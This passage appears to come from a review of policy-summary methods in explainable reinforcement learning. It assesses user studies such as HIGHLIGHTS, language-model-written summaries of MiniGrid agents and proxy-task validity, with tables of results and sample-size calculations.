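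Most of the tests used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the most relevant one, an agent has to find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps. The researchers made three agents. A goal-directed agent with a wide view succeeded in 93% of games, a short-sighted agent that saw only a small area succeeded in 77%, and an agent that acted at random never succeeded. The short-sighted agent's summary describes it as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. The random agent's summary includes that it picks up keys and drops them without using them.

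### Does the model make things up?

A language model can write a convincing account of behavior that never happened, so Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to check the summaries. The students first watched two minutes of each agent's play and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate claims and compared them, giving one point for a match and half a point for a partial match.

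Across eight agents, the model's summaries covered an average of 84% of the points the students had made, and the students accepted an average of 84% of the model's points. Admoni and colleagues describe both measures as consistently above 80%, but coverage was below that level for three agents and acceptance for two. Coverage was lowest for the goal-directed agent, at 69%. For an agent that navigated around walls, every student who checked the summary rejected its claim that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

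The summaries lost about a sixth of the possible points for accuracy, which seems like more than the "minimal" invention that the 2026 paper reports, although some of the loss came from partial matches. The check may also have missed errors, because two minutes of video is too little to verify a claim about consistency over 50 games. And some statements were almost bound to be right, since the model had access to the goal of unlocking a door and could infer that a trained agent would look for the key.

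The full sample summary in the 2025 paper by Admoni and colleagues contains an apparent error. It describes the goal-directed agent's behavior "across 70 episodes", but the researchers had recorded only 50. The number probably came from the limit of 70 steps per game in the language model's instructions. The summary also reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck and describes no failed games. The agent failed in 7% of the researchers' 500 test games, though perhaps for reasons other than getting stuck. A newer language model might avoid the wrong number, but instructions to look for recurring patterns could still lead it to leave out a rare failure.

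### Text against HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips

Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people to compare the texts with videos made by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and analyzed the results of 192. In the first task, participants watched two minutes of complete games played by either the goal-directed or the short-sighted agent. They then saw both summaries of that agent, rated each, and chose which better helped them understand its overall behavior. Of these participants, 75.5% preferred the text, which also received higher ratings on all eight questions.

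The preference is clear, but the task favored the text. People had just watched the agent play, so the clips only showed them more play, while the text added an interpretation. One of the eight ratings was for whether the summary provided insights that were not apparent from the video. Participants liked that the text gave reasons for odd behavior, such as unexpected turns. But the language model was given only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not the calculations behind the agent's choices, so any reason it gave was a guess.

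In the second task, each participant saw either texts or clips. For each of the three agents, they had to match the summary to one of three 20-second videos, so they had a 33% chance of guessing correctly. Both groups did better than chance. The table gives the difference between the groups as odds ratios from the 2025 version of the paper.

| Agent | Odds ratio for a correct match | p | Confidence |
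|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 0.58 | 0.31 | No significant difference |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 | No significant difference |
| Short-sighted | 1.39 | 0.39 | Higher with text (p = 0.0008) |

The 2025 paper does not specify whether a ratio above 1 favors the text or the clips. Either way, one format did better for the short-sighted agent and the other did better for the remaining two agents, and none of the differences was significant. The conclusion that people did equally well or better with the text is therefore too favorable to the text. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. The text made people more confident about the short-sighted agent but not detectably more accurate.

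No group in the study saw random clips or a few plain statistics. The three agents differed so much in how often and how quickly they unlocked the door that one sentence with those figures might have been enough to tell them apart.

Matching a summary to a video is also quite different from predicting an action. Someone who reads that the random agent has no clear strategy can pick out the video in which it wanders about and drops its key, but can't predict its next move better than by guessing, because it chooses each move at random. Participants could in principle have predicted the other two agents' actions, but the study didn't ask them to.

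### Summaries of language-model agents

Admoni and colleagues used a language model to summarize the behavior of agents that were small programs trained by reinforcement learning. Agents that are themselves language models already record much of their work as text, so researchers could skip turning observations into words. But these agents' runs can be much longer, and each round of summarizing could omit the one unusual event that a supervisor needs to know about.

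Participants in Kim and colleagues' study of coding agents only ranked the agents, so the study doesn't settle whether people could use such summaries to foresee failures. An experiment to test this would need to give one group a written summary of an agent's past runs and a comparison group randomly chosen excerpts of the same length, then ask both groups which new tasks the agent will fail.

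## How often do summaries beat random examples, and where does the benefit disappear?

Selected examples beat random ones in 12 of the 20 comparisons between the two, and random ones never did significantly better. Selected examples won seven of the nine comparisons with Pac-Man agents and five of the 11 in other domains. There is almost no evidence on whether a summary is better than no summary. Only one study compared a summary with a bare statistic on a scored task, and it found no clear difference.

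### The count

A comparison counts as a win only if people did significantly better on a task whose answers researchers could check against the agents. Confidence, satisfaction and preference don't count. If a study gives an overall result, the table uses it, so a gain on only some parts of a test isn't a win. Significance is as the researchers reported it, without further correction. The table leaves out intermediate versions of a method, explanations of single decisions, and results whose significance is unclear, such as those of *CAPS* and Pierson's thesis.

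"People" means everyone in the experiment, including groups that were not part of the comparison. "Choice" means picking the better agent, and "new situation" means recognizing or predicting what an agent does in an unfamiliar room.

| Study | Outcome, domain | People | Summary tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and Amir, experiment 1 | Choice, Pac-Man | 40 | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | Better |
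| Amir and Amir, experiment 2 | Choice, Pac-Man | 48 | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | Better |
| Amir and Amir, experiment 2 | Choice, Pac-Man | 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | Better |
| Huber and colleagues | Choice, Pac-Man | 134 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | Better |
| Huber and colleagues | Choice, Pac-Man | 134 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with overlay | Random clips with overlay | No clear difference |
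| Du and colleagues | Choice, robots among pedestrians | 40 | Searched situations | Random situations | Better |
| Solomon and colleagues | Choice, ball-collecting grid | 280 | Board with largest difference | Random board | Better |
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | Prediction, driving | 189 | Examples for the best viewer model | Random scenes | No clear difference |
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | Prediction, driving | 53 | The same, with full coverage | Random scenes | Better |
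| Huber and colleagues | Goal, Pac-Man | 134 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | Better |
| Huber and colleagues | Goal, Pac-Man | 134 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with overlay | Random clips with overlay | Better |
| Septon and colleagues | Goal, Pac-Man | 159 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips | Better |
| Septon and colleagues | Goal, highway | 127 | HIGHLIGHTS | Random clips | No clear difference |
| Septon and colleagues | Goal, Pac-Man | 159 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV states with charts | Random states with charts | No clear difference |
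| Septon and colleagues | Goal, highway | 127 | HIGHLIGHTS states with charts | Random states with charts | No clear difference |
| Huang and colleagues, 2018 | Taking control, highway | 60 | Critical states | Random states | Better |
| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (recognize), grid | 30 | Critical states | Random runs | No clear difference |
| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (recognize), grid | 30 | Unfamiliar places | Random runs | Better |
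| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (foresee), grid | 57 | Critical states | Random runs | No clear difference |
| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (foresee), grid | 57 | Unfamiliar places | Random runs | No clear difference |
| Amir and Amir, experiment 1 | Choice, Pac-Man | 40 | HIGHLIGHTS | First clips | Better |
| Solomon and colleagues | Choice, ball-collecting grid | 280 | Board with largest difference | Same board again | Better |
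| Huang and colleagues, 2018 | Taking control, highway | 60 | Critical states | One-minute drive | Better |
| Huang and colleagues, 2018 | Taking control, Pong | 72 | Correct critical states | Win rate only | No clear difference |
| Amir and Amir, experiment 2 | Choice, Pac-Man | 48 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS | No clear difference (better on one of three pairs) |
| *I Don't Think So* | Choice, Frogger | 74 | DISAGREEMENTS | HIGHLIGHTS | Better |
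| *I Don't Think So* | Traits, highway | 45 | DISAGREEMENTS | HIGHLIGHTS | No clear difference (better on one of two pairs) |
| Huang and colleagues, 2017 | Prediction, driving | 161 | Examples for the best viewer model | Perfect viewer's example | Better |
| Lage and colleagues | Prediction, patients | 147 | Imitation summary | IRL summary | Better |
| Lage and colleagues | Prediction, colored tiles | 147 | Imitation summary | IRL summary | No clear difference |
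| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Prediction, grids | 54 | Most informative | Least informative | No clear difference |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Prediction, grids | 108 | Highly informative only | Easy to hard | No clear difference |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Prediction, grids | 108 | Visually simple | Cluttered | No clear difference |
| Lee and colleagues, 2022 | Prediction, grids | 212 | Contrary to expectation | Earlier method | No clear difference |
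| Lee and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction, grids | 204 | Lessons with tests | Demonstrations only | Better |
| Septon and colleagues | Goal, Pac-Man | 159 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | Random states with charts | Worse |
| Septon and colleagues | Goal, highway | 127 | HIGHLIGHTS clips | Random states with charts | Worse |
| Menkes and colleagues | Taking control, highway | 160 | High-scoring drives | Low-scoring drives | Better |
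| Amitai and colleagues | Fault, highway | 13 | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No clear difference |
| Qian and Unhelkar | New situation, sorting robot | 24 | Animation and real robot | Animation only | No clear difference |
| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (recognize), grid | 30 | Unfamiliar places | Critical states | Better |
| *Counterfactual Trajectories* | New situation (foresee), grid | 57 | Unfamiliar places | Critical states | No clear difference |
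| *Toward Policy Explanations* | Team facts, rescue | 116 | Task chart | Animation | Better |
| *Decentralized Policies* | Team facts, several robot tasks | 20 | Plans and order rules | Separate graphs | Better |
| Admoni and colleagues | Matching to a video, MiniGrid | 192 | Written summary | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No clear difference |

Du and colleagues report no significance test, but their result still counts as a win because the gap would be significant even if each of the 40 people had given only one answer per condition (z ≈ 4.2).

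| Baseline | Comparisons | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Other unselected footage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No summary or a bare statistic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another method | 21 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

The benefit over random examples depends on the task. Selected examples beat random ones in six of seven comparisons on choosing an agent, three of six on recognizing goals, one of two on predicting actions, one of four on new situations, and the only comparison on taking control. No study compared a summary with random clips on naming a fault.

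Four of the five wins outside Pac-Man are also doubtful. One had an uncorrected p-value of 0.049. In another, the winning group scored barely above guessing. Solomon and colleagues needed the true scores to choose their board. The highway result on taking control came from ratings of intention and a test that probably overstated the result's certainty. Du and colleagues' search method is the clearest win outside Pac-Man.

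### The missing baseline

Only two of the 19 papers in the table had a group without any summary. One was the Pong group that knew only the win rate, and the other was a group in Solomon and colleagues' study that received only notices of updates. The comparison with the second group measured how often people let the agent play, which is not by itself right or wrong. Other research that included groups without summaries tested explanations of single failures or information about a real car, rather than policy summaries.

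Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a "No Explanation" group could read a plain description of the agent's next action. This would show whether people can work out the answer from one fact about the agent's behavior, without being told its reasons. Towers and colleagues tested such a description as one of their four explanations, and people who read it performed close to chance. A summary could be compared with a similarly simple baseline, such as the agent's average score and its most common cause of failure.

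### Why the benefit disappears

The lack of a clear difference in 20 of the comparisons has several likely causes. Researchers proposed most of them after seeing their results, and no experiment has isolated any of them.

After their first experiment, Amir and Amir suggested that summaries can lose their advantage over random clips when two agents are so alike that no clips separate them, or so different that any clips will. Their second experiment did not show this pattern. A proper test would compare agents of gradually increasing skill. If they are right, the benefit of summaries should rise and then fall as the gap between two agents widens.

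Random clips may also already show what people need to see. In Septon and colleagues' highway study, every clip shows a car's lane and speed, and selected clips did not help people rank the cars' goals.

Finally, a poorly trained agent's Q-values may make the algorithm pick the wrong moments, although the evidence for this comes only from people's preferences. Amir and Amir suggested avoiding this by combining the importance values of several agents. If a weak Pac-Man agent gives every move the same Q-value when a ghost approaches, a stronger agent's Q-values could still mark the moment as important. None of the experiments in the table tested combining agents' values.

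These causes have different consequences for someone inspecting an agent. If random clips already show what matters, the viewer loses nothing by using them. But if the algorithm picks the wrong moments or leaves out the cause of a fault, the viewer is missing information and can't tell. A table of significant and non-significant results doesn't show which of these happened.

### How many people would a study need?

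Some of the null results may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose 60% of people choose the better agent after random clips and 75% after selected ones. A study that gives each person one kind of summary and one question then needs about this many people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² = 7.84 × 0.4275 / 0.0225 ≈ 149.

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual answers vary in each group. Halving the gain to 7.5 points would roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

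Several questions per person reduce the number, but less than one might hope, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the next one right too. With m answers per person and a correlation of r between them, the required number becomes

n × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m.

If each person gives three answers, with an assumed correlation of 0.2 between them, each group needs 149 × 1.4 / 3 ≈ 70 people. Huber and colleagues had 33 or 34 per group, each making three choices. Under the same assumptions, a study of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%. The experiment on unfamiliar rooms had groups of ten for one of its tasks. Studies in which everyone sees every kind of summary, like those of Amir and Amir, can use fewer people.

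Small studies also overestimate the gains they detect. With groups the size of those used by Huber and colleagues, a difference must be about 15 percentage points to be significant. A real gain of ten points would usually go undetected, and if it did reach significance, the measured gain would be about 15 points or more. The 16-point gain on choosing agents without the overlay is close to this threshold, so the true gain may well be smaller.

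The number of tests also matters. Huber and colleagues report 17 p-values for their main hypotheses. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 58%. A strict correction for all 17 would require a p-value below 0.003, and only one of their three wins in the table meets that threshold (p = 0.00003). Such a correction is harsh for hypotheses with a predicted direction, but that result is clearly the strongest. Amir and Amir did adjust for multiple tests, and the differences they call significant remained so.

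### One game and a few research groups

Ofra Amir, one of the inventors of HIGHLIGHTS, co-wrote every paper that reports one of the seven Pac-Man wins, and at least eight of the 19 papers overall. This is no reason to distrust the results, and some of the papers report findings unfavorable to HIGHLIGHTS, such as its loss to charts. But the teams behind the other five wins over random examples were also testing their own methods. No independent team without a method to promote has yet confirmed any of these wins. Researchers are also less likely to publish a new method that fails to beat random clips, so the published share of wins is probably too high.

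Pac-Man and simulated driving account for 14 of the 20 comparisons with random examples. Pac-Man suits HIGHLIGHTS because the moments that reveal most about an agent, such as escaping a ghost or dashing for a power pellet, are also those where its choice matters most. In driving, selected examples beat random ones in only two of five comparisons. None of the 45 comparisons used an agent based on a language model.

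Many participants were crowd workers with little reason to study an agent closely. Huber and colleagues excluded 11 people from the choice task because they had not watched the videos properly, even though correct answers earned a bonus. In the same study, most people had last played Pac-Man more than five years earlier. An engineer about to release an agent would probably try harder and know more, but might also learn enough from random clips. Selecting clips could therefore help engineers more or less than it helped these participants.

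Milani and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that user studies take people's expertise into account. Only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed (24%) included a user study. The share was 22% in the later count of 74 papers, so testing on people does not seem to have become more common.

### Do these tests predict real decisions?

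In most of the tasks in the table, people only answer questions about an agent. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a task of this kind with a real decision. People saw photos of 24 plates of food and explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized.

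In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgment. In the second, 102 people judged the food themselves. Most of the 102 had the AI's recommendation and explanations, while one smaller group had only the recommendation and another had no help.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: correct when its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
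| Predicting the AI: people who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging the food: people who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |

The prediction task did not indicate that either explanation would help people more. But when people made the decision themselves, they resisted the AI's mistakes more often with the similar plates (p = 0.01). They preferred the other explanation, even though they overlooked more mistakes with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

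They suspect that mental effort explains the difference. Someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, while someone who has to judge a meal can just accept the recommendation. A third study, in which 11 people thought aloud while judging the food, fits this idea. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely. This is a further reason for caution about the ASQ-IT study, which encouraged participants to think aloud.

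People with explanations answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.02). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the significance test treated every answer as if it came from a different person. People with explanations also did no better than the AI alone. The comparison between the two explanations is more reliable because it compared each person's own results.

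A photo of lunch is also very different from a policy that acts over hundreds of steps, so the experiment can't show that prediction tests of policy summaries are misleading. It does show that success in such a test is not enough. A person who can predict a car's next move when that is the only task may not recall the summary while watching traffic. The two explanations loosely resemble clips and written summaries, since one gives examples and the other a description. Most people preferred the text in the study by Admoni and colleagues, but the food experiment suggests that this preference may not show which format helps people catch an agent's mistakes.

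Ratings did not predict scores in tests with game agents either. Towers and colleagues asked people how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The video averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the sentence about the next action averaged 3.50, although people were right almost twice as often with the video. The description of expected rewards had the lowest rating (3.01) but the second-highest accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, people who felt very confident were right only 21% of the time, slightly less often than by guessing.

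Researchers still often rely on opinions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats user studies as part of qualitative evaluation, and one of its examples is a survey of 31 students about videos that highlight what an Atari agent attends to. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure whether an explanation changes what people do. When a person works alongside an agent, researchers could measure how much the two achieve together or how often they get in each other's way. For debugging, they could ask what would have to change for the agent to act differently, such as how close a ghost must come before Pac-Man turns back. None of the 45 comparisons uses any of these measures.

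Gyevnar and Towers also point out that the choice of test limits which explanations researchers can assess. If an explanation states the agent's goal, asking participants to identify the goal is pointless, because they can just repeat it. This is a particular problem for written summaries, which often state the goal in the first sentence. To compare them fairly with clips, researchers need a task whose answer is not in the text, such as deciding when to take control. Even with better tasks, results from different studies would be hard to compare without shared benchmarks, which the field still lacked when Gyevnar and Towers wrote in 2025.
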